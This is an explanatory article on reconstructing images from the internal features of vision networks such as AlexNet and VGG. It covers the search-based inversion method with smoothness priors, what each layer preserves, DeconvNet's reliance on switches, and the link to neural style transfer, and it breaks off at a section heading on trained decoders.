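# Reconstructing images from the features of vision networks, and what it showed about what representations keep

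## What it means to invert an image network

A vision network takes the pixels of an image and computes from them, stage by stage, lists of numbers that serve some task, such as naming the object in the picture. Feature inversion tries to recover the image from the numbers at just one of those stages. Researchers began to apply it to large networks in 2014, mostly to learn about the networks themselves. Such networks learn millions of parameters from data, and nobody decides in advance what each stage should record, so researchers use inversion to check. If a method recovers the colour of a car from the numbers at some stage, either those numbers carry the colour or the method has guessed it from what cars usually look like. If every method fails, the colour may be gone by that stage, or the methods may be too weak. Much of the later argument is about telling these cases apart.

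### How AlexNet turns pixels into class scores

Most of the early experiments used AlexNet or a close copy of it. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) trained this network to sort pictures into 1,000 classes, using 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web images. In that year's ImageNet competition, the top five predictions of an AlexNet variant missed the correct label for 15.3% of test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. AlexNet has about 60 million parameters in eight layers, five convolutional and three fully connected.

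In a convolutional layer, small filters slide across the image. A filter in AlexNet's first layer covers a patch of 11 × 11 pixels with three colour values each, so it holds 363 weights. At each position the network multiplies the 363 pixel values by the 363 weights, adds up the products and adds a constant. The sum comes out large where the patch resembles the filter's own pattern, which might be an edge at a certain slant or a blob of one colour. Then the filter moves on by four pixels. An image 227 pixels wide has room for (227 − 11)/4 + 1 = 55 positions in each direction, so one filter produces a map of 55 × 55 sums, and the layer's 96 filters produce 96 such maps, or channels. (The 2012 paper gives the width as 224 pixels. A widely used copy of the network takes 227, and with that figure the arithmetic comes out.)

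Each sum then goes through a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, x), leaving positive sums unchanged and setting negative ones to zero. Krizhevsky and colleagues chose ReLU because it speeds up training. A small test network reached 25% training error six times faster with ReLUs than with tanh, an older and smoother function. Max pooling follows the first, second and fifth convolutional layers. It slides a 3 × 3 window over each map in steps of two and keeps only the largest of the nine values, which roughly halves the map's width. AlexNet also normalises the output of its first two convolutional layers, scaling a value down when neighbouring channels have large values at the same position.

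The later convolutional layers apply filters to the maps from the layer below, as the first layer does to pixels, and detect larger and more complicated patterns. In a similar network, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) found corners and colour edges at the second layer, textures such as mesh at the third, dog faces and birds' legs at the fourth, and whole objects in varying poses at the fifth.

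The outputs of the last three layers have no spatial layout. These layers are fully connected, so every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, wherever in the image they came from. AlexNet computes 4,096 numbers this way, then another 4,096 from those, and finally 1,000 scores called logits, one for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. The probability of class i is exp(aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ), where aᵢ is the logit of that class and the sum runs over all classes. With three classes, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

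The table below follows an image through the network. The last column, taken from *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014), gives the width of the image patch that a single number depends on.

| Output of | Grid | Channels | Numbers in all | Patch behind each number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input image | 227 × 227 | 3 | 154,587 | 1 pixel |
| Convolution 1 | 55 × 55 | 96 | 290,400 | 11 pixels |
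| Pooling 1 | 27 × 27 | 96 | 69,984 | 19 pixels |
| Convolution 2 | 27 × 27 | 256 | 186,624 | 51 pixels |
| Pooling 2 | 13 × 13 | 256 | 43,264 | 67 pixels |
| Convolution 3 | 13 × 13 | 384 | 64,896 | 99 pixels |
| Convolution 4 | 13 × 13 | 384 | 64,896 | 131 pixels |
| Convolution 5 | 13 × 13 | 256 | 43,264 | 163 pixels |
| Pooling 5 | 6 × 6 | 256 | 9,216 | 195 pixels |
| Fully connected 6 | none | 4,096 | 4,096 | whole image |
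| Fully connected 7 | none | 4,096 | 4,096 | whole image |
| Fully connected 8 (logits) | none | 1,000 | 1,000 | whole image |

The grid shrinks from 227 positions a side to 6, while each number comes to depend on more of the picture. The total count of numbers rises at first, as the first convolutional layer outputs nearly twice as many numbers as the image contains. The code becomes much smaller than the image only after the last pooling, when it has about a seventeenth as many numbers. Even then, the smaller count does not prove that anything is missing, because a pixel has only 256 possible values and a feature has far more. Finding out what survives requires examining the network's operations or trying to reconstruct the image.

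### Codes and the images that share them

The network up to a given layer is a function, Φ, from images to lists of numbers. The list Φ(x) is the representation of the image x at that layer, also called its features or code. A pre-image of a code Φ₀ is any image x for which Φ(x) = Φ₀. An invariance is a change to the image that leaves the code the same, or nearly the same. If a code has many pre-images, changing one into another is an invariance, so a complete list of pre-images would show everything the layer discards.

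Rectification can give different images the same code, because sums of −3 and −7 both become zero and later layers cannot distinguish them. Pooling can do the same, because if the largest value in a 3 × 3 window is 7, the output is 7 wherever that value sits, and the other eight values could be anything up to 7. AlexNet loses only some of this information, because neighbouring windows overlap by a row or a column and 95 other maps describe the same part of the image. The fully connected layers also lose information. A weighted sum that takes 9,216 numbers to 4,096 has at least 5,120 independent directions in which its inputs can change without changing its outputs, though this count doesn't show whether any real photographs differ along those directions. The softmax removes very little by comparison, since the only change to the logits that leaves its output the same is adding the same constant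 to all of them.

A classifier needs some invariance, because a dog on the left of the picture and a dog on the right should get the same label. Zeiler and Fergus measured their network's invariance by shifting, enlarging and rotating five images and tracking the features. Small changes to an image altered the first layer's features a great deal and the top layer's much less. The final output was stable when they shifted or enlarged an image but generally not when they rotated it, except for objects that look the same after turning. A test like this covers only the changes the experimenter thought to try. Inversion can in principle reveal others, because it starts from the code and searches for images that match it.

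Many images can match the same code, and the definition of a pre-image does not exclude those that look like static, as most grids of pixel values do. An inversion method therefore relies on a natural-image prior, an assumption about what real images look like, to choose among the candidates. The prior may be a handwritten rule, such as that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, or a second network may learn it from examples. Either way, the prior adds information that was not in the code.

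### A two-pixel example

A two-pixel example shows all of this. Suppose an image consists of two brightness values, and its code is the larger of them, as in max pooling. Suppose also that only two images ever occur, (3, 5) and (5, 3), and that they are equally common. Both have the code 5.

One way to invert the code is by search, starting from some image and adjusting it until its code is 5. Depending on the starting point, the search may end at (3, 5), (5, 3), or an image like (5, 0), which has the right code but never occurs. A good prior would exclude (5, 0), but it could not choose between the other two, since they are equally common and the code does not record which pixel was brighter.

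Another way is to train a decoder, a second network that learns from many pairs of codes and images to predict the image from its code. Training usually minimizes the squared error, the sum of the squared differences between predicted and true pixels. For a guess (a, b), the average squared error over the two images is (a − 4)² + (b − 4)² + 2, which is smallest at (4, 4). A decoder that always output (3, 5) would have a squared error of 0 half the time and 8 the other half, for an average of 4, compared with 2 for (4, 4). So training pushes the decoder toward (4, 4), the mean of the two images. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, call this mean the expected pre-image, the average of all natural images that could have produced the code, weighted by how common each one is.

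The name is slightly misleading, because an average of pre-images need not be a pre-image. The larger value in (4, 4) is 4, so its code is 4, not 5. In this example the average is not even a possible image, since both real images have unequal pixels. It has the correct total brightness, 8, but loses the order of the two pixels. The code specifies neither the order nor the total, since the image (5, 0) has the same code but a total of 5. The decoder learned the total of 8 from its training images.

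Feature error is the distance between the code of the reconstruction and the code of the original, and pixel error is the distance between the two images. If the original was (3, 5), the candidates compare as follows, with pixel error measured as straight-line distance.

| Reconstruction | Its code | Feature error | Pixel error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 5) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| (5, 3) | 5 | 0 | 2.83 |
| (5, 0) | 5 | 0 | 5.39 |
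| (4, 4) | 4 | 1 | 1.41 |

The impossible image (5, 0) has zero feature error but the largest pixel error. Among the candidates that differ from the original, (4, 4) has the smallest pixel error, yet it is the only one with the wrong code. A method that minimises one error can therefore do badly on the other even when it works correctly.

Neither distance means much as a raw number. Whether a feature distance of 0.1 is large depends on how far apart the codes of different images usually are. Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore divide the feature distance by the average distance between the codes of different test images, and Dosovitskiy and Brox divide the pixel distance by the average distance between test images. On either scale, 100% means the reconstruction is as far from the original as one test image is, on average, from another.

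### Inversion before 2014

The search method is almost as old as backpropagation, the standard procedure for training networks. Backpropagation calculates how the output error would change with each weight, and training then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Williams (1986), in *Inverting A Connectionist Network Mapping By Back-Propagation of Error*, kept the weights fixed and adjusted the input instead. He used a toy version of NETtalk, a network that converts spelling to pronunciation, and trained it on seven three-letter words, including "can", "con" and "war". To invert the trained network, he chose a target phoneme, set all the undetermined letter units to the same small value and adjusted them, typically for 50 rounds, until the output matched the target.

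The network could spell in this way, within limits. Given the vowel sound common to "car" and "con", it filled the gap in "c_r" with an a and the gap in "c_n" with an o. When Williams presented the phonemes of a whole word one at a time, the vowel letter was ambiguous at first, but the network produced the correct letter in every case once it received the following consonant. He noted that such problems generally have more than one solution, so one must either satisfy several targets at once or accept the solution nearest to the starting point.

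Others found the same procedure independently. Alexander Linden (1992), in the newsgroup post *Re: Network Inversion*, lists Williams's paper as the earliest he had found, followed by his own work with Jörg Kindermann on networks that recognised handwritten digits. In a 1989 paper, the two had pointed out that inversion easily produces counterexamples, which are inputs very close to the boundary between two classes. A person could label these correctly and add them to the training set, which would move the boundary. Linden also doubted that anyone could calculate the input directly, without a search, because the mapping from input to output is often many-to-one. Training a second network as the inverse of the first, an alternative that Mahendran and Vedaldi trace to Christopher Bishop's 1995 textbook, faced the same difficulty. None of the early search methods used a natural-image prior,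 an omission that hardly mattered with a few dozen input units but would matter with 150,000 pixel values.

Meanwhile, most computer vision used descriptors designed by people rather than learned features, chiefly SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform) and HOG (histogram of oriented gradients). Both start with the gradient at each pixel, which is the direction and strength of the local change in brightness. They sort the gradients by direction, into 8 bins for SIFT and 18 for HOG, and add up their strengths within small square cells to give one histogram per cell. They then group the cells into blocks of 4 × 4 cells for SIFT and 2 × 2 for HOG, rescale each block to a standard length and cap large values at 0.2. A SIFT descriptor is therefore a list of 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers.

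Both descriptors discard information by design, and Dosovitskiy and Brox identify what is lost from how the descriptors are computed. Taking gradients removes absolute brightness, building histograms removes exact positions, and rescaling removes the exact strength of the gradients. The descriptors' parts also closely resemble those of AlexNet. Mahendran and Vedaldi rebuilt both descriptors as convolutional networks, using filters for the directions, pooling for the cells and ReLUs for the cap, and needed only a few non-standard pieces.

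Two projects tried to reconstruct images from these descriptors. In *Reconstructing an image from its local descriptors* (2011), Weinzaepfel, Jégou and Pérez used SIFT descriptors taken at scattered points of an image. In *HOGgles* (2013), Vondrick and colleagues built a fast inverter trained in advance only for HOG. Its feature error was 66%, which the 2014 search method later reduced to 28%. Both projects concluded that the descriptors hold a good deal of information about the image even if no exact inverse exists.

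That seemed to conflict with a 2011 result by Tatu and colleagues, who showed that adding suitable noise can give any two images nearly identical SIFT codes. A code that two arbitrary images can share would seem to reveal little about either. Mahendran and Vedaldi answer that this noise has a fine, artificial structure that is very unlikely to occur in natural images. A SIFT code has wildly different pre-images among all possible grids of pixels, but far fewer among photographs. So we can't fully describe what a code contains without specifying the set of images its pre-images may come from.

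### Why DeconvNet is not inversion in this sense

By 2014, the deconvolutional network, or DeconvNet, was already a well-known method for producing pictures from the inner layers of a large network. Zeiler and Fergus attached it to a classifier much like AlexNet. The experimenter runs an image forward through the classifier, picks one activation in some layer, sets all the others in that layer to zero, and sends the result back down through the DeconvNet. At each layer, the DeconvNet undoes the pooling, applies a ReLU, and applies the layer's filters transposed, which amounts to flipping them vertically and horizontally. The result is a picture, often a crisp one, of the pattern that set off the chosen activation.

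Max pooling has no inverse because it discards the position of the maximum. Zeiler and Fergus get around this by recording the position of every maximum during the forward run, in what they call switches, and using them to put each value back where it came from. The switches are specific to each image and are not part of the code at the chosen layer, so they cannot be recovered from the code alone. In the two-pixel example, a switch would record whether the 5 came from the left or the right pixel, which the code leaves out.

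Several experiments indicate how much of the picture comes from such side information. In Zeiler and Fergus's *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013), a top-down reconstruction that used the positions recorded during max pooling showed many of the input image's edges. A reconstruction from a network with average pooling, which has no positions to record, showed no discernible structure. This suggests that the positions matter, but averaging also changes the values, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the positions. In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues built a network without max pooling, so the method had to run without these recorded positions, or switches. It failed to produce sharp, recognisable structure for the higher layers.

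Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) ran the most direct test in *Salient deconvolutional networks*. They ran an image through AlexNet, kept the side information from that run, and then generated a picture for a different neuron, chosen at random, or for a random mixture of all the neurons in the layer. The pictures barely changed, especially for deep layers, so they can't contain much information about the chosen neuron. They compare the side information to the phase of a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Phase records the positions of the waves, and if these are kept while the waves' strengths are scrambled, the edges of the original image remain visible.

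In their experiments, replacing the switches with a fixed rule that puts each value at the centre of its window made the pictures only slightly less clear. The ReLUs on the way down mattered more for recovering edges, and the ReLU masks, which record which units were positive in the forward run, mattered more for sharpness. (The original DeconvNet does not use these masks, though some related methods do.) For full reconstruction, the switches helped more than the masks. When Mahendran and Vedaldi trained decoders that received this side information along with the code, the pixel error with switches alone was 36% lower than with masks alone, and adding the masks to the switches cut it by a further 15%.

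In 2014, Mahendran and Vedaldi described the distinction as one between how a network arrives at an output and what information the output preserves. DeconvNet addresses the "how", so it can legitimately use the recorded positions as evidence. Zeiler and Fergus used it to visualise AlexNet's second layer and found artefacts, which they blamed on the first layer's stride of four pixels. They cut the stride to two and the filters from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7, and the new network classified images better.

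## 2014: searching for an image that matches the features

In late 2014, Mahendran and Vedaldi presented a method that, unlike DeconvNet, uses only the code at one layer. It is essentially Williams's 1986 search with a natural-image prior added. The search starts with an image of random noise and changes the pixels a little at a time until the network computes almost the same code from this image as from the original photograph. The search uses nothing from the photograph except its code, and the prior contains only general rules about smoothness and brightness, so if the result shows the shape of a particular animal, that shape must have come from the code.

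### What the search minimises

Every candidate image x has a score, and the search looks for the image with the lowest one:

E(x) = ‖Φ(σx) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λᵣR(x) + λₜT(x)

The first term, the loss, is the squared distance between the image's code and Φ₀, the code of the original, divided by the squared length of Φ₀. The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. A perfect match gives a loss of 0, and an image whose code is all zeros gives 1. R and T make up the prior. They are penalties that grow as the image becomes less like a photograph, and λᵣ and λₜ are their weights.

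R(x) sums the sixth power of each pixel's distance from the mean pixel value. Doubling that distance multiplies the pixel's penalty by 64, so R has little effect on ordinary values but heavily penalizes extreme ones. Mahendran and Vedaldi call this the α-norm, with α = 6.

T(x) is a version of total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ:

T(x) = Σ (r² + d²)^(β/2)

Here r is the difference between a pixel and its right-hand neighbour, d is the difference between the pixel and the one below it, and the sum runs over all pixels and all three colours. The standard form has β = 1 and favours images made of flat patches. With that setting, the reconstructions were dotted with isolated bright or dark spikes.

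The spikes arise because AlexNet samples the image coarsely. Its first filters move four pixels at a time and pooling thins the grid further, so the code constrains some points of the image more tightly than others, and the prior fills in the rest. Suppose the code requires one pixel to be 8 units brighter than a flat background. With β = 1, the total variation penalty is 27.3 for a lone spike and 37.6 if the four nearest neighbours are raised by 2 units to soften it. The spike has the lower penalty because total variation at this setting depends on the amount of change, not on how abrupt it is, and a single pixel has the shortest possible boundary. With β = 2, the differences are squared, so one large jump adds more than several small ones, and the penalty is 256 for the spike and 192 for the softened version.

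A higher exponent β also penalizes real edges more, because the edge of a roof against the sky is a large jump between neighboring pixels too. With β = 2 the spikes disappeared, but the pictures looked washed out. An exponent below 1 would match the statistics of real photographs better, but it makes the spikes worse. Mahendran and Vedaldi accepted the blur and used β = 2.

### Balancing the terms and running the search

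The three terms work together only if they have similar sizes. Dividing the loss by ‖Φ₀‖² keeps it between 0 and 1 near a good solution, whichever layer the code comes from. The factor σ is the average length of a natural image, treated as a vector of pixel values. It lets x have a length of about 1 while the network receives σx, an image of normal contrast. Normal contrast matters for the first few layers because they add constants suited to that range.

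Mahendran and Vedaldi then estimate the weights. If most pixels of an H × W image were at the edge of the normal range, B = 128, then R(x) would be about HW·B⁶/σ⁶, so they set λᵣ near σ⁶/(HW·B⁶) to bring the product to about 1. For T they replace B with a small fraction of B, such as 1%, because neighbouring pixels usually differ by much less than the full range. These are only starting points. In the experiments they fixed λᵣ at 2.16 × 10⁸ and varied λₜ. (The first number looks enormous, but the pixels of x are so small after rescaling that their sixth powers nearly vanish.)

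The search itself is gradient descent with momentum. Backpropagation carries the mismatch between the codes down through the layers and gives the rate at which E changes with each pixel. If ∇E(x) is the list of these rates and η is the step size, each step computes

μ ← 0.9μ − η∇E(x), then x ← x + μ

The quantity μ is a decaying sum of recent steps. It builds up in directions that stay the same from step to step and cancels in directions that keep reversing. After a few hundred steps, η drops to a tenth of its value, and the search continues until it converges.

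Because Φ is a chain of non-linear operations, the search may end in a local minimum, an image that no small change improves even though better images exist. Mahendran and Vedaldi still thought gradient descent was reasonable to try because it succeeds in training such networks, which is arguably harder.

### A first test on hand-designed descriptors

The method works for any representation with computable derivatives. Mahendran and Vedaldi tried it first on HOG and SIFT, where they could compare it with HOGgles. The work behind HOGgles, *Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection* (2012), starts with a detector that reports a car with high confidence where there is none. It presents four algorithms for turning HOG features back into images, and uses the images to argue that the features cause such mistakes.

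Over the first 100 images of the ImageNet validation set, the search had an average feature error of 28.1%, against 66.2% for HOGgles. The search took 60 seconds per image and HOGgles took 2 to 3 on the same processor, though a graphics processor made the search about ten times faster. Vondrick and colleagues had also tried a direct search and found it no better than HOGgles. Mahendran and Vedaldi credit their better result to their choice of prior and to having the exact derivatives of the descriptor.

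Feature error favours the search, however, because the search minimises nearly that quantity. When Dosovitskiy and Brox compared the two methods by pixel error, the error was 61% for HOGgles and 63% for the search. HOG omits absolute brightness, so matching HOG features alone does not ensure that the brightness is right. The 2014 result therefore shows that the search finds images with much more accurate HOG codes, but not whether those images are closer to the originals.

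The search did better still on a variant of HOG that uses bilinear binning, as SIFT does. Standard HOG assigns each gradient entirely to the bin nearest its direction, while bilinear binning divides it between the two nearest bins in proportion to its closeness to each. This change lowered the error from 28.1% to 10.7%. Bilinear binning records direction more precisely, but it also makes the search easier. In standard HOG, a small rotation of a gradient leaves the histogram unchanged until the gradient jumps to the next bin, so the derivative contains no information about which way to rotate it. The experiment does not show how much each effect contributed to the lower error.

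Dense SIFT, which computes descriptors on a regular grid, had an error of 10.9%, almost the same as HOG with bilinear binning, but its reconstructions showed much more detail. Mahendran and Vedaldi attribute this to HOG's heavier normalisation of blocks, which discards more of the image. Two representations can therefore be matched equally well even when one keeps much more information about the image.

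### AlexNet, layer by layer

Mahendran and Vedaldi then inverted every stage of AlexNet for 100 validation images that it had not been trained on. They ran the search with three values of λₜ, the weight of the smoothness penalty. The table gives the average feature error for the main stages and, in the last column, the λₜ they chose for the published pictures.

| Output of | Error, λₜ = 0.5 | Error, λₜ = 5 | Error, λₜ = 50 | λₜ chosen |
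|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 10.0% | 20.2% | 40.8% | 0.5 |
| Pooling 1 | 21.9% | 30.3% | 54.1% | 0.5 |
| Convolution 2 | 12.4% | 20.0% | 39.7% | 0.5 |
| Pooling 2 | 15.5% | 18.2% | 32.7% | 5 |
| Convolution 3 | 14.5% | 14.4% | 25.6% | 5 |
| Convolution 4 | 14.9% | 13.3% | 23.3% | 5 |
| Convolution 5 | 12.6% | 15.4% | 25.7% | 50 |
| Pooling 5 | 16.6% | 15.5% | 19.0% | 50 |
| Fully connected 6 | 12.4% | 14.2% | 18.6% | 50 |
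| Fully connected 7 | 12.8% | 15.4% | 17.1% | 50 |
| Fully connected 8 (logits) | 5.3% | 5.9% | 8.5% | 50 |

The error rarely exceeds 20% at the chosen settings. This surprised Mahendran and Vedaldi, who had expected a large learned network to be much harder to invert than HOG.

The reconstructions change more with depth than their errors do. The search recovers nearly the original photograph from the first few layers. The reconstructions become fuzzier but stay faithful through all five convolutional layers. The search produces an arrangement of parts similar but not identical to those in the original from the fully connected layers, and a viewer can still identify some of these parts in the reconstructions from the 1,000 logits. One test image was an abstract pattern outside the ImageNet classes, and every layer's code preserved distinctive features of it. Even the last layers therefore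 carry visual information beyond the identity of the training classes.

Some of the fuzziness comes from the prior. Mahendran and Vedaldi chose λₜ, the weight of the smoothness penalty, partly by eye to get pictures people could interpret, and they raised it tenfold between the fourth and fifth convolutions. With the weakest prior, the fifth convolution could have been matched with an error of 12.6%, but the setting they chose gives 25.7%. Differences between the pictures from these two layers therefore reflect both the deeper code and the stronger smoothness penalty.

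The logits have the lowest error in every column, 8.5% at the chosen setting, but produce some of the poorest pictures. Both results follow from the small size of the code. An image has 154,587 pixel values, and the logits impose only 1,000 conditions on them. A vast number of images meet those conditions, so the smoothness penalty can change the picture without worsening the match much. Increasing λₜ a hundredfold raises the error only from 5.3% to 8.5%. The first convolution imposes 290,400 conditions, more than there are pixel values, and smoothing the image violates many of them, so the same increase in λₜ raises the error from 10.0% to 40.8%.

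A low feature error therefore means only that the search found an image that closely matches the code, though many other images might match it too. A high error doesn't show that the code lacks information either. The original photograph has a feature error of zero at every layer, so any positive error means the search missed a better match. It may have stopped in a local minimum, or the prior may have favored a different image.

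### Many reconstructions from one code

A single reconstruction gives little idea of what the layer discards, so Mahendran and Vedaldi repeated the search from different random starting images. The layer's features probably determine whatever stays the same across the results, and they are invariant to whatever varies.

For a photograph of a flamingo, the reconstructions became more distorted the deeper the layer. From the second fully connected layer and the logits, the search returned several copies of the bird, or of its parts, at different positions and scales. The network computes nearly the same code from these pictures as from the original with its single flamingo. The invariance thus extends beyond the bird's position to the number of birds. (Dosovitskiy and Brox later disputed how much colour and position these layers lose.)

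Repeated searches can show an invariance by example, but they cannot prove that one is absent. Even if every run reproduces some detail, matching images without it may exist, because all the runs use the same prior and procedure and reach only the images that gradient descent can find from noise.

The prior rules out a huge number of such images. When Mahendran and Vedaldi made λₜ much smaller for the last layers, the codes matched very accurately, but the images barely resembled anything natural. These images are the full-sized counterpart of the image (5, 0) in the two-pixel example. Mahendran and Vedaldi conclude that the network has strong "non-natural confounders", images that look unlike any photograph but have almost the same code as a real one. The flamingo images come from a small, smooth part of the set of pre-images. That part may be enough for someone who wants to know how the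 network handles photographs, but it is a poor guide to everything the network treats as equivalent.

Many reconstructions contain large green areas, even when the original has none. Mahendran and Vedaldi argue that the network is responsible, not the smoothness penalty, because the penalty treats all three colours alike and the green remained as they gradually removed the penalty. The green also appeared in reconstructions of ten further images without green patches, and with a network trained to recognise places instead of objects. This is good evidence against the smoothness penalty as the cause, but it does not show what in the networks produces the green.

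### Reconstructing from part of a layer

The same search can match only some of the numbers in a layer, which shows where in the layer different information is stored. In one experiment, Mahendran and Vedaldi matched only the central 5 × 5 positions of each layer's grid. The smoothness penalty flattens any part of the image that has little influence on those positions, leaving a recognisable patch in a blank surround.

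The network's design limits how wide an area such a block can depend on. In the third convolution, each number depends on a patch 99 pixels wide, and neighbouring positions are 16 pixels apart, so five in a row cover 99 + 4 × 16 = 163 pixels. For the fifth convolution, the same calculation gives 227 pixels, the full width of the image. In some layers, the recovered patch was markedly smaller than this limit.

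This could have been a side effect of the prior, which blanks out regions of weak influence along with regions of none. But *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) reached the same conclusion by studying how strongly each pixel affects a unit. Influence within the patch approaches a Gaussian curve. It is strong in the middle, where a pixel affects the unit through many overlapping filters, and weak towards the edges, where a pixel does so through very few. The area that matters in practice is therefore only a fraction of the theoretical one, and the patch widths listed for AlexNet are upper limits.

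In another experiment, Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted two halves of the layer's channels separately. Krizhevsky and colleagues had trained AlexNet on two graphics processors, with half of the channels on each, and the halves exchange no information in the first two convolutional layers. One half produced mostly soft areas of colour and the other produced sharp edges and brightness, although nothing in the design or the training had assigned these roles.

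Krizhevsky and colleagues had already noticed the split in the first layer's filters, whose weights can be displayed directly as small colour pictures. Inversion showed that the split continues through the second layer. Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, found that it recurred when they retrained AlexNet, divided the early layers of other networks in two, or trained on photographs of places. They suggest that the split comes from a feedback loop in which the early part of a branch learns features that the later part can use, and the later part comes to rely on those features.

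The division may even exist in networks without branches. The first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, a Google network, are undivided. Voss and colleagues analysed how the filters in these two layers connect, and the strongest pattern separated colour from black and white. They also found clear specialisation in some of InceptionV1's branches, but in AlexNet's later layers it was too subtle to be sure of. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) reports examples in InceptionV1's later layers as well.

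### The 2016 version

Mahendran and Vedaldi's 2014 paper left some doubt about whether a match with 10% or 20% error was close enough to support conclusions about the network. In their 2016 paper, *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, they revised the method and tested the reconstructions more thoroughly. They added a hard limit on pixel values and changed the range penalty to treat the three colours of a pixel together. They also borrowed jitter from Google's "inceptionism" pictures. Jitter shifts the image by a few random pixels before each step, which partly compensates for the coarse sampling in the early layers and generally makes the result crisper. Step sizes now adapted to each pixel, and the search ran for 300 steps, then 50 more without jitter.

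A new constant, C, multiplies the loss, so a small C means a strong prior. Feature error is now measured relative to the size of the target code, where the earlier paper used the average distance between the codes of different images. On this scale the errors are 60.1% for HOGgles, 36.6% for the search on HOG, 11.6% with bilinear binning and 9.4% for dense SIFT. The rise from 28.1% to 36.6% on standard HOG therefore does not mean the method got worse.

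Mahendran and Vedaldi measure error in the features rather than the pixels because they want to study invariance. They are looking for images that differ from the original but have the same features, so a large pixel error can be a sign of success. This answers the complaint that their reconstructions don't look like the originals, but only if differences between reconstructions reflect the representation. Those differences could also arise because some searches stop further from a good match than others.

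To check, Mahendran and Vedaldi ran 24 searches from different starting images for each of 24 photographs. The feature errors of the 24 runs had a standard deviation of about 0.02 or less at every setting except C = 1, the strongest prior. But they recommend a strong prior for the deepest layers, where the most striking distortions appear. For those layers, they relied on whether the network assigned the reconstruction to the same class as the original. With a suitable prior, it did so in more than 80% of cases for most layers. The network therefore classifies most of the scrambled pictures the same way as the originals, though it may classify up to a fifth differently.

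A small experiment tested whether the prior makes the reconstructions easier for people to understand. Thirteen participants unfamiliar with the research saw pairs of reconstructions of the same image from the same layer and chose the one whose content was easier to make out. The reconstructions came from four stages of AlexNet and used no prior, a weak one or a strong one. Participants preferred having some prior to having none at every stage, and for the deepest layers they clearly preferred the strong one. A separate comparison found that, for those layers, the strength of the prior had little effect on how closely the statistics of brightness gradients matched those of real photographs. People's preference there evidently depended on something that gradient statistics don't capture.

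The 2016 paper also covers two newer networks. VGG-M resembles AlexNet but has more filters, spaced more closely, and its reconstructions were sharper. VGG-VD-16 has many more layers, each with small 3 × 3 filters, and loses detail more gradually. Despite the extra layers, reconstructions of a red fox from VGG-VD-16's last three convolutional layers resembled those from AlexNet's fifth, and they preserved the nose and eyes better.

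Running the search several times on VGG-VD-16 also showed different invariances at different depths and, as with AlexNet, produced repeated and misplaced parts. From one of the last convolutional layers, reconstructions of a spoonbill had its legs in different positions. Those of an abstract painting kept its texture, but the corners, edges and colours of individual patches varied. From the second fully connected layer, the search produced repeated birds, as it had with AlexNet's flamingo, and tended to enlarge things. A monkey's eye was about 20% larger, and the patches of the painting were about 70% larger.

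### From inversion to style transfer

By then, the search was also being used outside the study of networks. In *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) used it to render a photograph of the riverfront in Tübingen in the style of well-known paintings, including van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. They searched for an image that matched the photograph in one set of features and the painting in another.

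For the photograph, they match the features of a single layer, as in ordinary inversion. For the painting, they need features that record colours and brushstrokes but not where things are, and they had developed these for an earlier project. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe a texture by how strongly each pair of channels is active together. If Fᵢₖ is the value of channel i at position k, they compute

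Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ FᵢₖFⱼₖ

for every pair of channels i and j, which gives a table known as the Gram matrix. Suppose that a layer has three positions, where one channel has the values 1, 0, 2 and another has 0, 3, 1. The entry for this pair is 1×0 + 0×3 + 2×1 = 2. Shuffling the positions of both channels in the same way leaves the entry at 2, because the sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. The Gram matrix thus keeps which features occur together and discards their arrangement. Starting from noise and matching these matrices in all layers up to the fourth pooling of a 19-layer VGG network, Gatys and colleagues produced natural textures that were almost indistinguishable from the originals.

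Style transfer minimises a weighted sum of the two mismatches, αL(content) + βL(style). The β here is a weight, not the exponent in total variation. In *Image Style Transfer Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2016) describe the algorithm as a combination of their texture model and Mahendran and Vedaldi's inversion method. They take the content from one layer in the fourth group of convolutions and the style from five layers spread through the network. When α/β is 10⁻⁴, the result is mostly a texture made from the painting, and hardly any of the photograph is visible. At 10⁻¹, the photograph is clear and the style is weak. Generating an image of about 512 × 512 pixels could take up to an hour on a graphics processor.

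The effect of the content layer on the pictures agrees with what the inversions had found about depth. When Gatys and colleagues match the photograph at a layer in the second group, the features fix so much fine detail that the painting's texture looks merely laid over the photograph. At the fourth group, the features leave edges and colours freer to change, and the objects look as if they were painted in that style. This fits the plain content reconstructions from the same network, which were almost perfect from the first three groups, while those from the last two kept the objects and their arrangement but lost the exact pixels.

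Gatys and colleagues obtained these results without a smoothness penalty or any other explicit image prior. Mahendran and Vedaldi got unnatural images with a weak prior, but those images came from AlexNet's last layers. Gatys and colleagues used only convolutional layers, whose codes constrain the image much more tightly. They also replaced max pooling with average pooling because it gave slightly better pictures, so their reconstructions come from a modified network.

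In style transfer, the painting also partly acts as a prior. Gatys and colleagues note that the texture features from the lower layers could count as a prior specific to the style image. Mahendran and Vedaldi likewise interpret the method as inversion with a prior copied from a texture. They agree that it generally gives more pleasing images, but they prefer a generic prior for studying a deep layer, because the texture features add low-level information that the layer itself may not contain. For research, they suggest combining one photograph's deep code with many different styles. This would produce very different images that share the code, which might reveal invariances that restarting from noise would miss.

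## 2015: training a second network to reconstruct the image

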